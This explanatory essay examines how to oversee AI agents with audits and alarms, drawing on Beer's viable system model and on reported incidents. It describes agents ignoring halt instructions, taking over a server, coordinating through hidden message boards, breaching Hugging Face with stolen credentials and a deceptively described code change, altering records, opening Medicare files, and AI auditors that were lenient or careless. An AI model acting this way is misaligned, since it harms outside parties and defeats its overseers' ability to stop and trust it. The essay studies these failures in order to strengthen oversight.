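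An agent has some reason to ignore a halt notice in a command's output, because anyone who controls a server can put text there, and an agent that obeyed all such text would be easy to hijack. This doesn't excuse ignoring the same instruction in the conversation. Munirathinam's results come from a single-author preprint that mostly tested older models on harmless tasks, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. The large differences between models are probably the more lasting finding, and they mean a company has to test the particular model it uses.

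A more reliable method is to stop the agent without relying on it to comply. Munirathinam also had the software that runs the agent watch for the halt notice and end the session as soon as it appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials. Munirathinam acknowledges that the design guarantees this result, but it shows that the mechanism worked with six models. The mechanism would not stop an agent that found a way to act outside that software.

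In the July incident, OpenAI caught its agents misusing a tool but didn't prevent it from happening again. On 5 July, it found that agents had taken control of the package server, so it shut the server down and revoked their credentials. It brought up a replacement the next day and resumed the tests on 7 July, using new agents with the same dispositions and the same sort of impossible tasks. By the evening of 8 July, they had started a message board on the replacement. Most of the agents in the attack stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's report says that the company linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, so neither event seems to have been a response to an alarm at OpenAI.

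### AI models as auditors

People can't read everything that large hierarchies of agents produce. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than thirty working years for the whole set. Jarmak points out that organizations with large codebases were already short of reviewers before agents began writing code.

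METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. It could not have done the investigation in six days without them. But METR says they were often unreliable, and thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators still had a lot of text to search, though less than before.

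The AI auditors were also too charitable. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The auditor's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second auditor review the case, and that auditor suggested the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the message board. But that approval came from others involved in the plan, so it didn't excuse the agent.

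METR saw no clear case of an auditor lying, though it isn't confident it would have noticed. It had reason to worry, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. ViableOS uses a model from another provider as its auditor to reduce this risk. That should help with shared blind spots, but it doesn't show that either model is right.

Nor does agreement between two AI auditors. Suppose that they each judge the same 100 actions. Both pass 85 of them, both reject 5, and they disagree about the other 10, with each passing half of those. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of actions, so two auditors who passed actions at random at that rate would agree in

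0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases. A standard measure called kappa gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Jarmak uses the same numbers and adds an extreme case in which two auditors pass everything, so they agree 100% of the time but find no problems.

To test an AI auditor, a company needs cases where it already knows the answer. A sample of ordinary work contains too few bad actions for this. If only two actions in 100 are bad, missing one changes the auditor's measured success rate by 50 percentage points. The wholesaler could insert forty false payment records among genuine ones and count how many the auditor finds. The repeat readings in Gujarat were a similar check, and they gave the pollution auditors a reason to be accurate. The wholesaler would use its check to decide how far to trust the auditor. A person would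 still have to read some transcripts in full to learn about faults that nobody had thought of inserting.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's own report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both describe several warnings that OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued until the server failed on 4 July. Another alert the next day led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but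 the managers in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board.

None of these alerts led OpenAI to discover the attack in time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off the attackers on 13 July, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool raised a separate alert about agents breaking into the company's internal systems. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and almost eight weeks after the first warning, the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident.

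More alarms would not have helped much, because the one on 27 June had reached people who understood a good deal of what was going on. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the run, or a route to somebody who would. Beer's timed escalation might have provided that route. The agents were still using the message board on 30 June, so with a recovery time of three days the alert would have moved up a level that day, giving managers eleven days before the attack. But a simple clock started only by the alert of 5 July would have reset when the replacement server made everything look normal again, the day before the new board appeared. This is why an alarm should close only after several normal days.

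OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the system's developers already knew what to look for. The rule will be harder to keep if most pages are false alarms, since each pause delays someone's research.

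A sporadic audit would have had a good chance of finding the message boards, because agents had been leaving messages on the server since mid-May. When investigators examined part of the server's storage after the attack, they estimated that over 90% of the entries that were not messages related to cheating on hacking tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. By then, anyone opening twenty entries at random would almost certainly have found something strange, without needing to read the transcripts. The share of strange entries was probably lower in June, but an inspector would have had about eight weeks of visits to find one. Nobody had designed a monitor for messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and Beer wanted audits to fill this kind of gap.

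Finding the boards would not have been enough, as 27 June showed. An inspector would also have needed to report to somebody with the authority to stop the tests and a reason to take the finding seriously. METR's investigation could not examine why this failed, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that no redaction important to its conclusions went unexplained. A commenter on LessWrong objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that official accident investigators have. METR praised OpenAI's cooperation but admitted that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Beer's auditor faces the same difficulty when the fault may lie with the people he reports to.

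### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after that.

This case is harder for both channels than the attack on Hugging Face. The hundreds of agents in that attack worked for days, left traces in many places, and eventually overloaded a server. One agent that opens some files may leave a few lines in one transcript. If inspectors read 0.06% of actions, as in the earlier example, they would almost certainly miss those lines. The agent itself would have to recognize that it had done something wrong and report it, and the evidence on reporting gives little reason to expect that.

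An automatic alarm at the boundary would have had a better chance. Software can check every outside site an agent contacts against a list of those its task requires, and hold any connection to an unlisted site until somebody approves it. This works even if the agent sees nothing wrong with opening the files. The list will sometimes block legitimate work, and it won't help if the agent finds a route around the software, as the ExploitGym agents did.

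Audits can still shorten the delay afterwards. Once a company has learned of one kind of breach, it can search its old records, if it has kept them, for similar breaches that no alarm caught at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used improved methods to review the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that some of the same behaviour had been growing during training.

OpenAI knew about the files from some time in August, so the last part of the delay was in telling the people responsible for Medicare. Beer's alarm ends with the people who set policy inside the organization, and his model doesn't say when they must tell an outsider whom their operating units have harmed. A company could settle that beforehand by adding a second time limit to the alarm, a deadline for telling the affected party that starts running when the policymakers learn of a breach.

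## What can neither an audit nor an alarm decide?

An auditor compares what agents did with a standard, and an alarm goes off when something crosses a threshold. Somebody has to choose the standard and the threshold first. Suppose the wholesaler's directors decide to pay small suppliers as late as the law allows. An auditor can confirm that the agents are doing this, and an alarm can warn the directors whenever an agent pays a supplier early. Both channels would be working as designed, and they would make the suppliers worse off by helping the directors enforce the policy.

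### The box at the top

In November 1971, Beer explained his model to Salvador Allende by drawing it. Beer was thinking of the president as he drew the box for policy (System Five), but Allende said that here at last were the people. Beer was so impressed that he often retold the story.

It was a generous answer, but a whole people can't call an audit or respond to an alarm. Someone has to act in their name, and the model doesn't say how they should choose or remove that person. Its diagram is the same whether that person represents the people or has seized power. Beer saw the difficulty, and wrote in 1989 that perhaps the president embodies the people, or perhaps a gang of thugs takes over the presidency, as happened in Chile in 1973.

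Allende's opponents seem to have noticed this before the coup. Beer reported that they sent him messages in July 1973 saying that Cybersyn was the best project of Allende's government and that Allende's successor would continue it, without the "nonsense" about worker participation. Beer found the messages obnoxious, but nothing in the design would have stopped a new government from doing so. *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023) draws a similar lesson from Evgeny Morozov's podcast about the project, that the same technology can serve completely different political goals.

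### Ulrich's objection and the replies

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, put the problem in philosophical terms in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). He borrowed Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides decisions about what ought to be. He argued that Beer's model offers only the theoretical kind. It explains how a system keeps itself stable, but the system's goals come from somewhere else. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a room at 18 degrees, but somebody has to decide whether 18 is right for the people in it.

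Ulrich thought a model for organizing people should help them with that decision. In Chile, he saw a system built for efficient production, which only helped workers become better tools of industry. He accepted that the government's purpose was democratic socialism, but in a passage Thomas quotes, he called the system itself closer to "managerial fascism".

He also had a practical objection to timed escalation. A manager who chooses which problems to pass on can learn which ones her staff will solve themselves, and can protect her staff from a vindictive superior. Automatic escalation takes away that protection. Beer assumed that the level receiving an alarm would send help, but a ministry that wanted to close plants could use the same alarms to choose which ones to close.

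Beer published a reply to Ulrich in 1983 and returned to the question of purpose in his 1989 paper, arguing that observers attribute purposes to a system, often idiosyncratically. The biggest confusion of his professional life was over what a health system is for, a question to which he found as many answers as there were interests involved. In his view, the model "does not create the problems that it makes explicit".

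That is a fair defence against the charge of tyranny, since a model doesn't itself coerce anyone. But anyone who makes it concedes much of Ulrich's argument, because the model doesn't help a manager whose hospital has six competing purposes choose between them. Beer probably came closest to filling this gap with the public meter, which people could have used to show that they disliked the goals themselves.

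Thomas defends Beer with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's account of freedom, which compares freedom to a playing space. A person's freedom depends on how easily she can get what she wants within the space, how large the space is, and who fixed its boundaries. For example, a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch has no trouble if the organizers provide both. She would have a larger space if they also provided juice, but the organizers set the boundaries in either case.

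According to Thomas, Ulrich overlooked the size of the space. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher production could therefore have made many people freer, even if the workers didn't set the targets.

This is a good answer to Ulrich's complaint about productivity. But Ulrich also asked about the boundaries, as did Patrick Rivett when he asked in 1977 who controls the controller. Thomas replies to this that the model is value-free and can't be held to account for how people use it. He then judges Allende's government by Karl Popper's test of whether citizens can change their government without bloodshed when a majority wants to. Allende does well, but the test concerns elections and a constitution, so he would have done equally well if Beer had never gone to Chile.

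Popper's test also suggests asking whether the people affected by an organization with audits and alarms can remove those who set its standards. The wholesaler's shareholders can dismiss its directors, but a small supplier waiting to be paid can only stop selling to it.

### What a system does

An organization's survival shows little about whether its purpose is good. A protection racket can be a viable system in Beer's sense. It has collectors, territories that keep two collectors from visiting the same shop, a boss who divides the money, someone who watches the police, and a family that decides what business they are in. It may well send someone to check that the collectors aren't keeping too much, and it has an alarm for raids.

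Beer didn't think that survival proved even competence. An organization may exist without existing effectively, he wrote, "witness universities", or efficiently, "witness hospitals".

Beer's best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *The Heart of Enterprise*, he used it to argue against inferring a system's purpose from its designers' intentions. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops as they were needed. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in parts. But Beer's car kept breaking down in new ways while he waited, so to him the arrangement was a system for not supplying spare parts.

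Taken literally, the maxim would make audits pointless, because a system whose purpose is whatever it does can never fail. Any system also does many things, and somebody has to choose which of them count as its purpose. The maxim seems more useful for comparing a system's intended purpose with its apparent one. The wholesaler's directors could write down what the payments team is for, and somebody who hasn't read their statement could write down what it appears to be for, based on a year of records. If the second answer is "holding on to small suppliers' money for as long as possible", the directors will have learned something that checking individual payments wouldn't have shown. They may still decide that they are happy with that purpose.

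### A thousand village shops

Suppose the wholesaler's founders set it up to supply village shops. It has 1,000 of them as customers, along with some supermarkets. Its agents keep proposing small improvements, such as a slightly higher minimum order or one weekly delivery instead of two on a remote route. The directors allow any change that raises profits and loses no more than 1% of the remaining village shops. They also have an alarm that goes off if more than 3% of these shops leave in a month.

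The agents make two changes a month, each of which loses 1% of the shops. About 2% therefore leave every month, and the alarm stays silent. After thirty months and sixty changes, the number of village shops left is

1,000 × 0.99^60 ≈ 547

Even if auditors examined all sixty changes, they would find that the agents had estimated each one correctly and kept to the rule. Profits have risen, so the reports look good too. The directors would have refused if the agents had asked at the start for permission to lose 453 village shops, but no single request involved more than ten.

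In this example, the alarm compares each month with the one before. A fixed standard is safer, but it can also fail. Suppose a complaint must pass ten steps before the customer gets a refund, and the directors let the share of complaints passing each step fall by up to 5% from its original level. If every step falls by the full 5%, all ten would pass an audit, but the share of complaints that end in a refund would drop to 0.95^10, or about 60%, of what it was.

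A program like Cyberstride might have spotted the loss of shops, since it looked for new trends, but only if somebody had made the number of village shops an indicator. The directors in this example hadn't, because they thought their rule already protected the shops.

### Drift in a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to humanity. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But according to the paper, a more important reason is that these systems can't function without human work and thought. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, because they don't need to tax them, and so have less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every state might be in that position. Changes in one system would also spread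 to others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers might spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

All of this could happen without any AI model disobeying anyone. Each model could meet its own goals while society drifts away from what people want, so an audit of any one model would find nothing wrong, and an alarm would have nothing obvious to detect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that does not come from a single agent causing a single defining event.

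The argument also shows that people in charge can hear an alarm and still not act on it. The village shops don't reveal this weakness, because the wholesaler's directors can still change their rule once they learn what has happened. But strikes and mass protests work as alarms largely because the people in charge need the people who take part. If a government no longer needed its workers or soldiers, it would still hear them, but it would have much less reason to respond.

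Critics doubt that things would go this far. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by one of them, argues that the story is convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want, or if a few people end up with most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Because the problem would be gradual, people could deal with it later, when they understand it better.

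Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist, and they may do so before the thing they fear has arrived. He therefore expects serious social conflict, which could redirect or reverse the process.

The point about capital is a strong argument that not everyone would be disempowered, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no capital. Even in the notes' account, economic power would become highly concentrated. It is also unclear how much alignment would help. Most agents work for companies and governments, so an agent that does exactly what its developer wants can still strengthen an organization whose goals most people don't share.

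The suggestion to wait seems the weakest. Jedlička is probably right that people would notice, as would the village shopkeepers. But the shopkeepers would have more influence over the wholesaler in the third month, when it still depends on them, than in the thirtieth. The notes describe a version of the story in which people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, and see warnings about it as attacks on their status. If that happened, waiting wouldn't improve their understanding.

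### Measuring the total

To catch this kind of drift, the wholesaler would need a dated record of its starting point that the operations office can't revise. It would then measure the total change since that date. If the directors had set a 10% limit on the total loss of village shops, the eleventh change, in the sixth month, would have crossed it.

The figures also have to describe what happens to the people named in the purpose. The share of decisions that followed the rules was 100% throughout, so the directors would have learned nothing from it. For refunds, the wholesaler should count how many complaints succeed from start to finish. Somebody should also check whether the directors could still reverse the changes. If the wholesaler has sold its small vans and dismissed the drivers who knew the remote routes, the directors may have lost that ability long before the number of lost shops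 reaches any limit. A simple test would be to present all sixty changes to the directors as one proposal and ask whether they would approve it today.

For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also use the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. But they admit there is often no external reference point for judging how well a society serves its people, and leave open the level at which human influence would become critically weak.

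The baseline is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilization is still organized around human flourishing, and asks how anyone would determine this. If a decline began long before AI, a baseline taken today would treat an already bad situation as normal.

Even with a good baseline, a measurement can't distinguish drift from sensible adaptation. If village shops are closing everywhere, a wholesaler that refuses to look for other customers might go bankrupt. Beer asked whether a system that keeps adapting will still be able to recognize itself, and recalled the old puzzle of whether an apple is still the same apple after someone takes a large bite out of it. The directors can measure how much the company has changed, but they still have to decide whether it is the same company.

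A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility would solve the problem. The term is used in several ways, but it roughly means an AI model's willingness to let people correct it. The wholesaler's agents would have accepted correction at any point in those thirty months, but nobody knew there was anything to correct. Corrigibility would help more if it included telling the directors what they would want to know.

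### Setting intent without seeing decisions

Many plans for overseeing AI agents rest on the idea that people only need to set intentions and constraints, because audits and alarms will catch the exceptions. This argument has four premises:

1. People can say in advance what they want and what they forbid.
2. If each decision respects what they said, the decisions are also acceptable together.
3. Audits and alarms catch the decisions that don't respect it.
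4. The exceptions teach people enough to keep the policy up to date.

The opposing view is that people have to see a good many ordinary decisions, or they will set policy badly.

**Saying what they want.** People do this all the time. Shareholders don't read invoices, and a legislature writes one law for millions of cases it will never see. The directors don't have to think of everything either, since a gateway can hold irreversible actions and they can revise their rules. But people often learn what they want by looking at cases. In common-law countries, judges have built up much of the law by deciding one dispute after another. Beer's works manager had the exact dimensions of the sheet of metal but didn't know it was for ashtrays. This objection is stronger for a new activity than for paying invoices, where people have had centuries to find out what goes wrong.

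The village shops show that acceptable decisions do not always add up to an acceptable result. Limits on the total change would solve this, but only for totals that somebody has thought to track.

No set of checks will catch every exception, but it is enough to catch most kinds of trouble before they do serious harm. People can't realistically read ordinary decisions instead when agents take a million actions a day. But the July attack gives a reason to doubt that checks will catch even most kinds of trouble in time. The agents altered some of their records, and hundreds of copies kept silent together, so the exceptions that people miss may be the worst ones.

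**Learning from exceptions.** The directors can't tell from exceptions alone whether one kind of payment is riskier than another. Suppose they see twenty payments that went wrong last month, and fifteen of them were to new suppliers. They might conclude that new suppliers are risky and tighten the rules. But if 75% of all payments go to new suppliers, these payments go wrong no more often than the rest.

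They could ask the operations office for the overall percentage, which takes a minute and doesn't require reading any ordinary payments. That works when they know what to ask. Missing rules are harder to find, because audits and alarms mostly detect violations of existing ones. A random sample of ordinary decisions can reveal them. If one decision in ten raises an issue that the policy doesn't cover, a director who reads thirty has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

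If the directors who set policy learn only from exceptions and do nothing but answer alarms, their organization has a problem much like one that Beer described in his 1989 paper. He quoted a journal's warning that without intelligence (System Four), operational management and policy can collapse into each other, leaving policy "a mere functionary". He compared such an organization to a cat with its higher brain disconnected, which kicks when prodded but can't plan.

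With AI agents, the directors who set policy could become functionaries even if the intelligence function is working well. Suppose agents study the market, draft three policies and recommend one. Directors who haven't seen an ordinary decision for years have little basis for rejecting the recommendation, so they approve it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians in this position, who formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is.

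In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the critic sees nothing wrong with handing over control to a well-aligned AI. The critic argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to something better. Directors who read ordinary decisions will also be tempted to start making them, as the participants in Leonard's exercise were. Reading old invoices also leaves directors less time to consider whether village shops will exist in ten years.

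The case for handing over control depends on somebody first establishing that the AI is well aligned, and directors who can't judge its advice are poorly equipped to do that. They may also get worse at judging that advice over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators who only watch an automatic plant lose the skills they need when they have to take over. The directors' temptation to interfere seems easier to deal with, because they can review last month's decisions, which they have no power to change.

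How much a director needs to read depends on what she hopes to learn. Reading thirty decisions a month, at eight minutes each, would take her four hours and soon acquaint her with the common kinds of case. But she would have to read about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing an issue that comes up in one in a thousand, and at that pace it would take her more than eight years. For issues that rare, she has to rely on what other people, or the agents, choose to show her.
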